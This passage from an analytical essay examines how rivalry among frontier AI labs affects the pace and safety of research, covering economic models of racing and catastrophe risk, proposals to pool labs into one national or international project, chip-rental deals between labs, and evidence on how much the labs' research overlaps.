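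The richest labs have a stronger record overall. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models based on the Transformer (the design most of them still use), with scaling laws, which predict how models improve as compute grows, and with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. An older study, *Who is leading in AI* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), found a similar pattern when it traced the methods in the ten largest publicly documented language models back to the companies that first published them. The models used Google's methods most, even without counting DeepMind, which Google's parent company ran separately for most of that period. They used OpenAI's about a third as often, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's.

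A simple count of methods can mislead, because a few matter far more than the rest. Epoch AI describes an experiment that estimated a gain in training efficiency of more than 20,000-fold. Most of it came from the switch to Google's Transformer and from DeepMind's finding that labs should train smaller models on more data. The total is uncertain because it extends results from small models to runs about 100,000 times larger. But if it is even roughly right, many refinements like MLA would together improve efficiency less than the Transformer did.

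The Transformer's inventors ran their experiments on a single machine with eight chips, according to Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, so a less wealthy lab might also have invented it. Barnett listed 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and estimated from the original papers that about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 methods listed for its own model, although companies are more likely to cite their own work.

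Barnett's estimates leave out unpublished failures and much of the later testing on large models, so these discoveries took more computation than estimated. Among methods whose experiments needed significant computation, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. Small labs may therefore find it harder to contribute, even if a clever idea still takes little computation to try at first.

These lists show that useful methods came from several organizations. Even without DeepSeek, the credit is divided among Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. But the lists don't show whether the industry would have missed a method if its inventor had never existed. Dasgupta and Maskin quote the biologist Peter Medawar, who thought that if James Watson and Francis Crick hadn't discovered the structure of DNA, Linus Pauling would almost certainly have done so very soon. Another lab might likewise have found MLA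 a few months after DeepSeek did.

The order of publication isn't always the order of discovery, either. One of the American labs may have been secretly using something like MLA before DeepSeek described it. The lists also omit failed attempts. Google may have originated more methods because its researchers chose better ideas, or because they had the resources to try more. Without knowing how many attempts each lab made, nobody can replace the example's 20% with an actual figure.

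## The case that rivalry speeds progress by raising effort

A lab with no competitors could take its time over its next model, because its customers would have nowhere else to go. On this view, the main effect of having several labs is that each risks losing customers if it waits. Even if they all tried the same ideas, each would try them sooner, and with more compute, than it would without rivals.

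### What a lab gains by getting ahead

A company works harder on a better product the more that product would add to its profits. A monopolist already earns good profits from its old product, and a new one would partly replace them. A company in a crowded market has smaller profits to replace, so it gains more from the new product. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1962. Managers with no rivals to fear may also ease off, enjoying the "quiet life" that John Hicks called the best of all monopoly profits.

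Joseph Schumpeter had argued the reverse in 1943. Companies pay for research only if they expect to earn the money back, and they can't if competition pushes prices down to cost as soon as a new product appears.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models both effects with two firms that are either tied or one step apart. This table shows the incentives for two labs, using invented profits in billions of dollars a year.

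| | Labs avoid a price war | Labs undercut each other |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of a lab that is ahead | 8 | 8 |
| Profit of each lab in a tie | 4 | 1 |
| Profit of a lab that is behind | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from breaking a tie | 4 | 7 |
| Gain from catching up | 4 | 1 |

Undercutting gives tied labs more reason to pull ahead, but gives a lab that has fallen behind less reason to catch up. Which effect is larger across an economy depends on how many industries have tied firms. When competition is mild, tied firms make little effort to pull ahead, so most industries stay tied and tougher competition speeds up innovation. When competition is fierce, ties break quickly and laggards are slow to catch up, so most industries have a leader and a discouraged follower, and more competition slows innovation. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U.

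### Evidence for the inverted U

Aghion and colleagues looked for this shape among 311 companies listed in London, from 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5%, close to that of the median industry. Innovation can also affect competition, since a successful innovator can drive out its rivals, so they checked the result using changes in competition that came from privatizations, the European single market and action against monopolies, and found the same shape. R&D spending, a more direct measure of effort, also followed this shape, but too few companies reported it for the result to be statistically significant.

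Later studies disagree about how general the pattern is. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers. British firms may have been more closely matched, which could explain the difference. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh (2025), in *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, studied individual drug projects and found that when American regulators gave one company's drug a "breakthrough" designation, rivals' responses generally followed an inverted U, depending on how competitive the market had been beforehand.

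In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, Gelman (2025) reanalyzed the British data with different statistical methods and found a probability of over 99% that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. But Gelman assumed that the curve has the same shape in every industry, and warned that the result depends on this assumption.

The review *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) concludes that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, and that competition helps innovation more often than it hurts. Griffith worked on the original study, so the review is not independent of it. The review cites evidence that innovation rose substantially after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. But it also cites a study of American cartels that found more innovation while the cartels operated, apparently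 because the companies had more money for research.

The leading AI labs are probably close enough to count as tied, so tougher competition should make them work harder. But the curve relates innovation to profit margins, not to the number of companies, so it can't show whether five labs would work harder than three. If Gelman's concern is right, AI may not follow the British curve.

### A model of three racing labs

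*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. The lab chooses what share to use for capability research, which aims to make its models more powerful. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Each lab keeps the same shares throughout the period.

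A lab chooses its research share to maximize

chance of no catastrophe × discount for delay × (value of the lab + prize × chance of winning it)

The prize is commercial leadership, which in the baseline is worth three times as much as surviving without winning. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by about 1.08. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals that are level with each other therefore has a 55% chance of winning, up from one in three if all three were level. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all of them with nothing.

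Going slower gives safety research more time, so the labs know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but people also live with dangerous systems for longer. In the baseline, the extra knowledge matters more. When all three labs race, delaying them all by a month would lower the cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risk, by about 8.25 percentage points.

If only one lab speeds up by a month, it adds a third of that hazard, or 2.75 points. Its expected payoff rises by 0.25% because the money comes sooner and by 2.5% because its odds of winning improve. The added hazard cancels these gains, so no lab has a reason to change its speed.

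A common rule that sets one research share for every lab has a different trade-off. Speeding up all three labs by a month adds the full 8.25 points of hazard and gains only 0.25%, because one of the labs will win the prize in any case. The best rule for the labs as a group therefore slows them until another month's delay would remove only 0.25 points. In general, racing labs stop speeding up when the hazard that a month's delay would remove equals

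N × r + κ × (N – 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (a half). For three labs this comes to 8.25%.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
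| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The racing labs keep their findings private, so two labs learn nothing from a third. Adding the third lab shortens the takeoff period from 27.7 months to 18 only because every lab then works harder.

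That extra work has diminishing returns. If a lab cuts its research share from 50% to 25%, its takeoff period lengthens from 18 months to only 22.1. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of research compute, as it would with a parallelization exponent of 0.5, so half the compute gives 71% of the pace. On its own, this would stretch 18 months to about 25.5. But the slower lab also reaches the later stages when it has more chips, which recovers some of the lost time. The formula for a research share x is

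months = 12 × log₂(1 + √(50% ÷ x) × 1.83)

At 25%, the square root is 1.41 and the result is 22.1 months. The formula also shows why the common rule can reach 69 months only by cutting research to almost nothing.

### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

The 18-month takeoff is an input to the model. It, the number of labs, and the 75% chance of catastrophe all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, then set κ so that this would be their best choice. So the model calculates how much slower the labs would go under a common rule, but it doesn't show that rivalry produces an 18-month takeoff.

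The 69-month figure depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe. When Gan assumed a 25% chance at full speed, the best common research share rose to 0.72%, which by the formula above would make the takeoff period about 48 months. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose 50%, because they would go faster than that even with no prize for being early. Surveys of AI researchers give median general estimates of 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the figure should be higher for a full-speed takeoff.

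Danger matters this much because it is the only thing in the model that makes a lab limit its research. Revenue from customers during the takeoff period doesn't count toward a lab's payoff, so a lab loses nothing by moving chips from customers to research. If AI were harmless, a monopolist and rival labs would all do as much research as the model allows. The model is therefore good evidence that competition can weaken labs' caution, but little evidence about whether it would speed up safe research. Arrow's argument is more relevant to that question.

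Extra labs don't always make the others work harder, either. The table assumes that, at a given research share, three labs create the same total danger as five. When Gan instead gave each lab a fixed amount of danger, the competitive pressure for speed peaked at three labs and weakened with more, though total risk still rose with every lab added.

### Other models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion under a different assumption about resources. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own compute. In this paper's model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources, and each splits its share between speed and safety. When more firms divide the pool, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed, so total speed increases even without additional chips.

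They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect to be harmed more than helped by artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

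Rivalry can also lead to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time and watch what the other does. Safety advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. If safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, the outcome depends on h, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

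- If h is below (1 – g)(α – β), the firms race, and they can't sustain a safe pace.
- If h is between (1 – g)(α – β) and (1 – g)α, either racing or a safe pace can last.
- If h is above (1 – g)α, a safe pace can last and constant racing can't.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. In one example with h = 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up does well if the rival then slows down too. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. Whether the firms race can therefore depend on what each expects the other to do.

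Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain, because a firm that can hide a new model until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay between developing a model and releasing it is short enough. The labs' secrecy may therefore increase effort as well as duplication.

There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half. Each unsafe move increased a player's chance of a setback at the end. People were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had, and they also tended to take more risks when they fell behind. Raising the maximum risk from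 60% to 90% made no significant difference. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed. Everyone in the experiment also had a rival, so the results can't show how much slower people would have gone alone.

### When rivals can copy

Copying weakens the incentive to race. If every lab could match a new model the day it came out, the lab that paid for the research would gain no lead. Griffith and Van Reenen describe this as the extreme case of Schumpeter's argument, in which instant copying leaves companies with no reason to do research.

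Spence's *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984) showed that when research leaks to rivals, each firm has less reason to pay for it, but the industry needs less research to reach a given level of technology. For example, suppose five labs each need findings that cost $100 million to produce. If nothing leaks, they spend $500 million in total. If half of each lab's findings reach the others and no two labs do the same work, each lab needs to spend only $33 million, or $167 million in total. If everything leaks, $20 million each is enough. But then each lab's spending helps every rival as much as it helps the lab itself, so a lab may prefer to let the others pay. Spence proposed subsidizing research, which restores the incentive without stopping the leaks.

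Ceccagnoli found support for the discouraging effect in a 1994 survey of American industrial research. Imitation by innovating rivals discouraged companies from investing, but the effect was weaker when more of their rivals did not innovate.

For AI labs, distillation makes the problem more pressing, since a rival can train on a model's outputs soon after its release. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) presents an economic model in which distillation can benefit users by raising the quality of available models. That benefit could shrink over time if copying leaves the original lab with too little reason to build the next model.

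Slow copying may instead keep a race going. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, a follower automatically learns the leader's old technology whenever the leader moves ahead. This keeps the firms close together, where competition gives them the most reason to innovate, but still leaves the leader something to gain. The effect of copying therefore depends a lot on how long a lead lasts. By Gan's estimate of κ, a six-month lead over two level rivals gives a lab a 44% chance of the prize, while a one-month lead gives it 35%, barely more than the one-third chance it would have with no lead.

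Gan also considers the extreme case, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. The labs then slow to the same 69-month pace as under a common rule. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps a lab win the prize. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward, so a lab that wants to arrive a month earlier has to accept the full increase in danger instead of a third of it.

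Gan lists several reasons why real publication would fall short of this. A delay before publishing gives the lab a head start, which brings back part of the contest. Labs could still do some of their research in private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

A more important limitation for the question of duplication is that Gan sets the shared pace by the average of the labs' research shares, so three labs that publish everything advance no faster than one lab working alone with the same share. If their research added up instead, with no repeated work, the formula would give a takeoff period of about 12.5 months at a 50% share. Publication could speed up or slow progress, depending on whether the work saved by sharing outweighs the loss of effort.

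### Whether the extra speed is good

People who agree that rivalry makes labs work harder disagree about whether to welcome it. Competition authorities generally welcome it because they expect rivals to force established companies to keep improving, giving customers better products as well as lower prices. Some of them would also distrust an agreement among labs to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) discusses why labs held back models in the summer of 2026. It lists some cynical explanations, including that the labs wanted to shut out competitors or had run out of compute, but also suggests that what they were seeing may have frightened them.

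Others see the extra speed as the main harm. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down and give safety research time to catch up. Their support may be partly self-interested. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may want industry-wide rules because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

Gan's common rule doesn't settle the disagreement, because it maximizes the labs' combined payoff and leaves out what customers would lose by waiting an extra four years for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Gan also tested a compromise between speed and safety, a common rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than a year. Under this rule, the labs would spend 7.7% of their compute on capability research and finish in 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe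 would fall from 75% to 47%.

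## The case for pooling the labs in one project, and the case against

A common speed limit would leave the labs as separate companies. Some people would go further and combine the labs, or at least their research, in one project. This would remove most of the race, along with the secrecy that leads labs to repeat each other's experiments.

### What a pool would gain

A pooled project could run one set of experiments and use the resources it saved to test other ideas. It could also keep a record of failures, so researchers could check whether a colleague had already tried an idea and what went wrong.

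The pool could also train a model on more chips than any one lab has. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. OpenAI could have trained a much larger model on its own by running fewer experiments, though a pool could do so without cutting experiments.

### Who has proposed one

The best-known proposals aim mainly at safety or national security, not at saving money on repeated work.

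In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. The promise would not have reduced duplication before that point, and it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI's principles of April 2026 omit the promise, although the charter was still on the company's website in June. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

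Other proposals would put the US government in charge. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI its top recommendation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is concerned with espionage and judges that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that Washington would take up the idea of an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027.

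The most detailed plan is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI. It proposes an international project modeled on Intelsat, the satellite organization that a group of governments founded in 1964. The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to chip production, such as the Netherlands and Japan. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to develop the models. The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights (its trained parameters), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

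The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could stop. Forethought accepts that larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the ability to pause at a dangerous point is worth it.

### Eleven months of growth

The five largest labs together had 3.5 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, the time OpenAI would need to match the whole pool by itself is

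12 × log(3.5) ÷ log(4) ≈ 11 months

Pooling would therefore give the largest lab about eleven months of growth at once. This could happen only once, because no other large labs would be left to add.

The pool's computing power might also grow more slowly than OpenAI's has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so OpenAI quadrupled its own partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. A pool that started with almost half of those chips would have less room to increase its share. If the pool's computing power tripled in a year when OpenAI's alone would have quadrupled, the pool's advantage would fall from 3.5-fold to 2.6-fold.

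The eleven months also depend on the size of the largest lab and on whether the pool can use every chip:

| Case | Pool's compute ÷ largest lab's | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimates, fourfold yearly growth | 3.5 | 11 months |
| Median estimates, threefold yearly growth | 3.5 | 14 months |
| Google DeepMind at the top of its range | 2.8 | 9 months |
| Without DeepMind's and Anthropic's chips | 1.9 | 6 months |

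DeepMind relies on Google's own TPU chips, while Anthropic uses a mixture of TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's. Epoch AI's conversion to H100-equivalents compares the chips' peak speeds, not whether they can run the same software or work together on one model. A pooled project could avoid much of this problem by running separate experiments on each type of chip. A single enormous training run would be harder, especially since the chips are in data centers far apart.

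The calculation also assumes that the pool would keep the labs' customers and use the same share of its chips to serve them. A government project might drop the customers. If about half the chips serve users, as at OpenAI in 2025, moving those chips to research would double the pool's research compute, as much as another six months of growth would add. But the project would lose the revenue that pays for new chips, and taxpayers would have to replace it.

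### How large a national project could get

Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that an American national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's training, and would come about two years earlier than the trend at the time implied.

Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. At its peak, the Apollo program cost 0.8% of US economic output, which would be about $244 billion a year today. Three years of that spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Alternatively, the government could gather most of the AI chips that American companies were likely to have by then, about 27 million H100-equivalents, which would allow a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than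 New York City uses on average. They thought that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it.

They also estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and move it forward by about a year, close to the eleven months above. The rest of the two years comes from spending more, getting priority for electricity, and taking chips from companies that aren't frontier labs, all of which a government could do without reducing duplication.

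An Apollo-sized budget looks less impressive now that private spending has grown. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US output. Berg and Ho warn that even with a large budget, a lab making such a big jump would first need experiments and rehearsal runs at intermediate sizes, which take time however many chips it has.

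### What mergers do to research

Economists have argued about whether two companies discover more after they merge, which is a smaller version of pooling. In *A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation* (2017), Giulio Federico, Gregor Langus and Tommaso Valletti modeled companies trying to invent competing products. Each company ignores the profits its success would take from its rivals. Once two of them merge, their owner takes that loss into account and spends less on research at both labs.

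Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo replied in *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation* (2018) that the owner may do better to close one lab and put the whole budget into the other, so that it never pays for the same discovery twice. Each dollar of research then has a better chance of producing something new, which can justify a larger budget. In that case, the merger increases innovation.

Whether an owner of two labs should close one and give its money to the other depends on how quickly returns fall as a lab gets more money. Suppose each lab has $100 million and an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 36%, because in 4% of cases both succeed and one discovery is wasted. The owner should close one lab if a single lab with $200 million would have a 40% chance of success, but keep both if it would have only a 30% chance.

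With a parallelization exponent of 0.5, doubling one lab's budget would raise its chance of success from 20% to less than 30%. If returns within a frontier lab fall that quickly, a sensible owner of all five labs would keep several teams working separately, even though that would mean paying for some duplicate discoveries.

In *Horizontal Mergers and Product Innovation* (2018), Federico, Langus and Valletti ran simulations in which mergers reduced innovation and left consumers worse off. But they assumed that merging brings no cost savings or knowledge sharing, which are the main benefits people would hope to get from pooling AI labs.

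The evidence from mergers is discouraging for pooling. Justus Haucap, Alexander Rasch and Joel Stiebale found in *How Mergers Affect Innovation* (2019) that research spending and patenting fell substantially after mergers between drug companies in Europe. Some of the fall in spending may have come from cutting repeated work, which would be good, but the fall in patents suggests that the companies lost some discoveries too. The merged companies also still had competitors, while a pool of all the American frontier labs would have none at home.

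### Bureaucracy, China and concentrated power

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make a broader case against pooling in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024; updated March 2025). They expect a single project to be more bureaucratic, and think that fewer projects could mean less innovation.

If a pooled project were badly run, there would also be no better-run rival to overtake it. When one of five labs wastes a year on a poor plan, the other four carry on. At a parallelization exponent of 0.5, the pool's extra compute would less than double the pace of research. A pool that got half as much out of its compute and staff as OpenAI does would therefore be slightly slower than OpenAI alone.

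The effect on China is harder to predict. A longer American lead would give the US more time to slow down when AI became dangerous. But Hadshar and Davidson think pooling could prompt China to combine its own labs, perhaps more efficiently than the US. They think it could also lead China to try to hold the US back by blockading Taiwan, the center of advanced chip production. If both countries gained eleven months, the American lead would not grow, and both would reach dangerous systems sooner. A government that had promised to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

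Pooling might not stop espionage either. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help, but it would also be a more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several labs, though they say they aren't experts in this.

Critics of pooling mainly object that a single project would have too much power. Rival labs have the expertise to notice a competitor's wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models to keep up, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A single project wouldn't face this pressure, and it would probably work so closely with the government that neither could act as a check on the other. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of the country. Laws could require the project to sell its models and accept outside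 oversight, but a very powerful project might ignore them.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralization is "probably net bad", but stress that they are very uncertain. They could be wrong if, for example, regulation fails to restrain racing companies or China can't get enough chips to respond. To address the concentration of power, Forethought's later plan for an international project would give every founding member access to kill switches in the data centers and have each hold part of the encrypted model weights. But a project that needs the cooperation of nine governments could be even more bureaucratic than a national one.

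Hadshar and Davidson argue that the rising cost of training won't necessarily force the labs to merge, as some people expect. Even if a single project would be cheaper, two could split the revenue and each cover its costs, provided AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train.

One proposal is to pool only part of the work. A central project could do pretraining and safety tests, then share nearly state-of-the-art models with private companies, which would train them further and compete to sell access. This would avoid repeating a major part of training while preserving competition in the later stages. Another option is to keep the labs separate but require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model.

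### How the Manhattan Project used several methods

A single project can still try several approaches, as the wartime Manhattan Project did. It needed uranium-235 for a uranium bomb, but less than 1% of natural uranium is in this form. Uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the rest, so the project had to separate it using a tiny difference in weight, and nobody knew which method would work on an industrial scale.

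The project built plants for three methods at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The electromagnetic plant sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones curved more sharply. The gaseous diffusion plant pumped a uranium gas through barriers full of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules passed through slightly more often. The thermal diffusion plant put a liquid uranium compound between a hot surface and a cold one, and the lighter molecules tended to collect on the hot side. The project also built reactors to make plutonium, a different bomb material.

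The three enrichment methods began as alternatives, but from March 1945 engineers ran them in sequence. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to about 0.9%, gaseous diffusion raised it to about 23%, and the electromagnetic plant raised it to about 89%, enough for a bomb. Competing companies would have found it difficult to combine the methods this way if each had kept its own secret.

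But the project's leaders did not choose thermal diffusion at first, because they doubted that it would work. The physicist Philip Abelson developed it separately for the Navy. In 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, heard about the Navy's progress and recommended the method to General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project. If the project had absorbed Abelson's work two years earlier, its leaders might have cancelled it. The example supports trying several methods in one project, but it also shows the value of a team that the project doesn't control.

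### Renting chips to a rival

AI companies have begun to pool some of their chips without merging, by renting them to each other. SpaceX, whose own lab had the least compute of the five at the end of 2025, has become a major supplier to its competitors. Since May 2026, it has expanded the deal that gave Anthropic use of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion under contracts running to 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Three months at that rate would almost equal the cost of all Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

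Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month until June 2029, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026; the headline total is in Singapore dollars). The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) describes another contract with an unnamed customer for $1.11 billion a month.

These deals let leading labs use a trailing lab's chips. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic had. At fourfold yearly growth, adding a quarter to Anthropic's compute equals about two months of growth. The real gain was probably smaller, because Anthropic had already grown by the time it signed the deal.

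Renting achieves much less than a full pool would. Anthropic gets SpaceX's chips but not its research findings, so the two companies can still pay for the same failed experiment. SpaceX also remains a competitor. It said in its share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting out capacity there. And some of the rented chips will serve customers instead of supporting research. Google's cloud division, for example, said its deal would help it meet demand.

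The companies can also end these arrangements far more easily than they could undo a merger. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compared what the two companies had told regulators, either can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX said it could easily rent the chips to someone else or use them for its own models if Anthropic left.

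## How much the labs' research overlaps

A pooled project would save a lot of compute only if the labs are running the same experiments. Outsiders can't see those experiments, so they can only judge the overlap from the designs some companies publish, how finished models behave, and cases where two labs announced the same discovery.

### Similar designs

Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they build their best models. But a company that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also reveals its architecture. This table uses developers' technical reports to compare four such models, released between December 2024 and August 2025.

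| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Experts used per token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | Multi-head latent |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 235 billion | 22 billion | 8 of 128 | Grouped-query |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 8 of 384 | Multi-head latent |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4 of 128 | Grouped-query |

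All four are Transformers that use a "mixture of experts". Each model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of its small networks, called experts, which saves compute. The developers trained all four first on trillions of tokens of text, then on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning.

The models differ in how they save memory. DeepSeek and Moonshot use MLA, a compression method from DeepSeek. gpt-oss uses grouped-query attention, in which several parts of the model share the numbers stored for earlier words, and half of its layers use only the last 128 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each have one extra expert that processes every token. Moonshot used a newer method, based on the Muon algorithm, to adjust the parameters during training.

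Companies can share a design without repeating each other's research. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot could read about DeepSeek's design for free, and it did new research by testing changes to it. It found that adding experts improved the model for the same amount of training computation. It also used half as many attention heads, the units that relate words to each other, as DeepSeek-V3, because doubling them reduced the model's prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2% but increased the computation needed to process a long text by 83%.

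Two companies could also publish different designs after running many of the same failed tests. A published architecture shows only the final design, but most of the compute went into the search for it. It also leaves out much of what labs guard most closely, such as the exact training data and reinforcement learning rewards. OpenAI is the only one of the five largest labs in the table, and its flagship models may be built differently from gpt-oss.

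### Models that make the same mistakes

Researchers can study how any lab's models behave, even if the lab publishes nothing. Two models that give the same correct answer may have nothing else in common, so a better test is whether they make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

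Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures were different.

Models also respond similarly to questions with no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or as a weaver.

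These results are good evidence that the models are similar, but weak evidence that the labs did the same research. The labs train on much of the same public text, so their models can pick up the same misconceptions and clichés. That text now includes a lot of writing by other companies' models. A lab may also have trained its model on the outputs of a rival's model, a method called distillation, which would make the two models more similar while reducing the research the lab had to do.

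The tests can exaggerate the similarity too. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more than a third of the time. If the official answer is wrong, every model that gives the right one appears to make the same error. This would affect the best models most, since they make fewer real mistakes.

### Discoveries made more than once

The sociologist Robert Merton (1961) argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* that it is normal for several people to make the same discovery independently. He noted that this theory had itself been discovered several times. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton thought many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have had more, because scientists often abandon their work when someone else publishes first.

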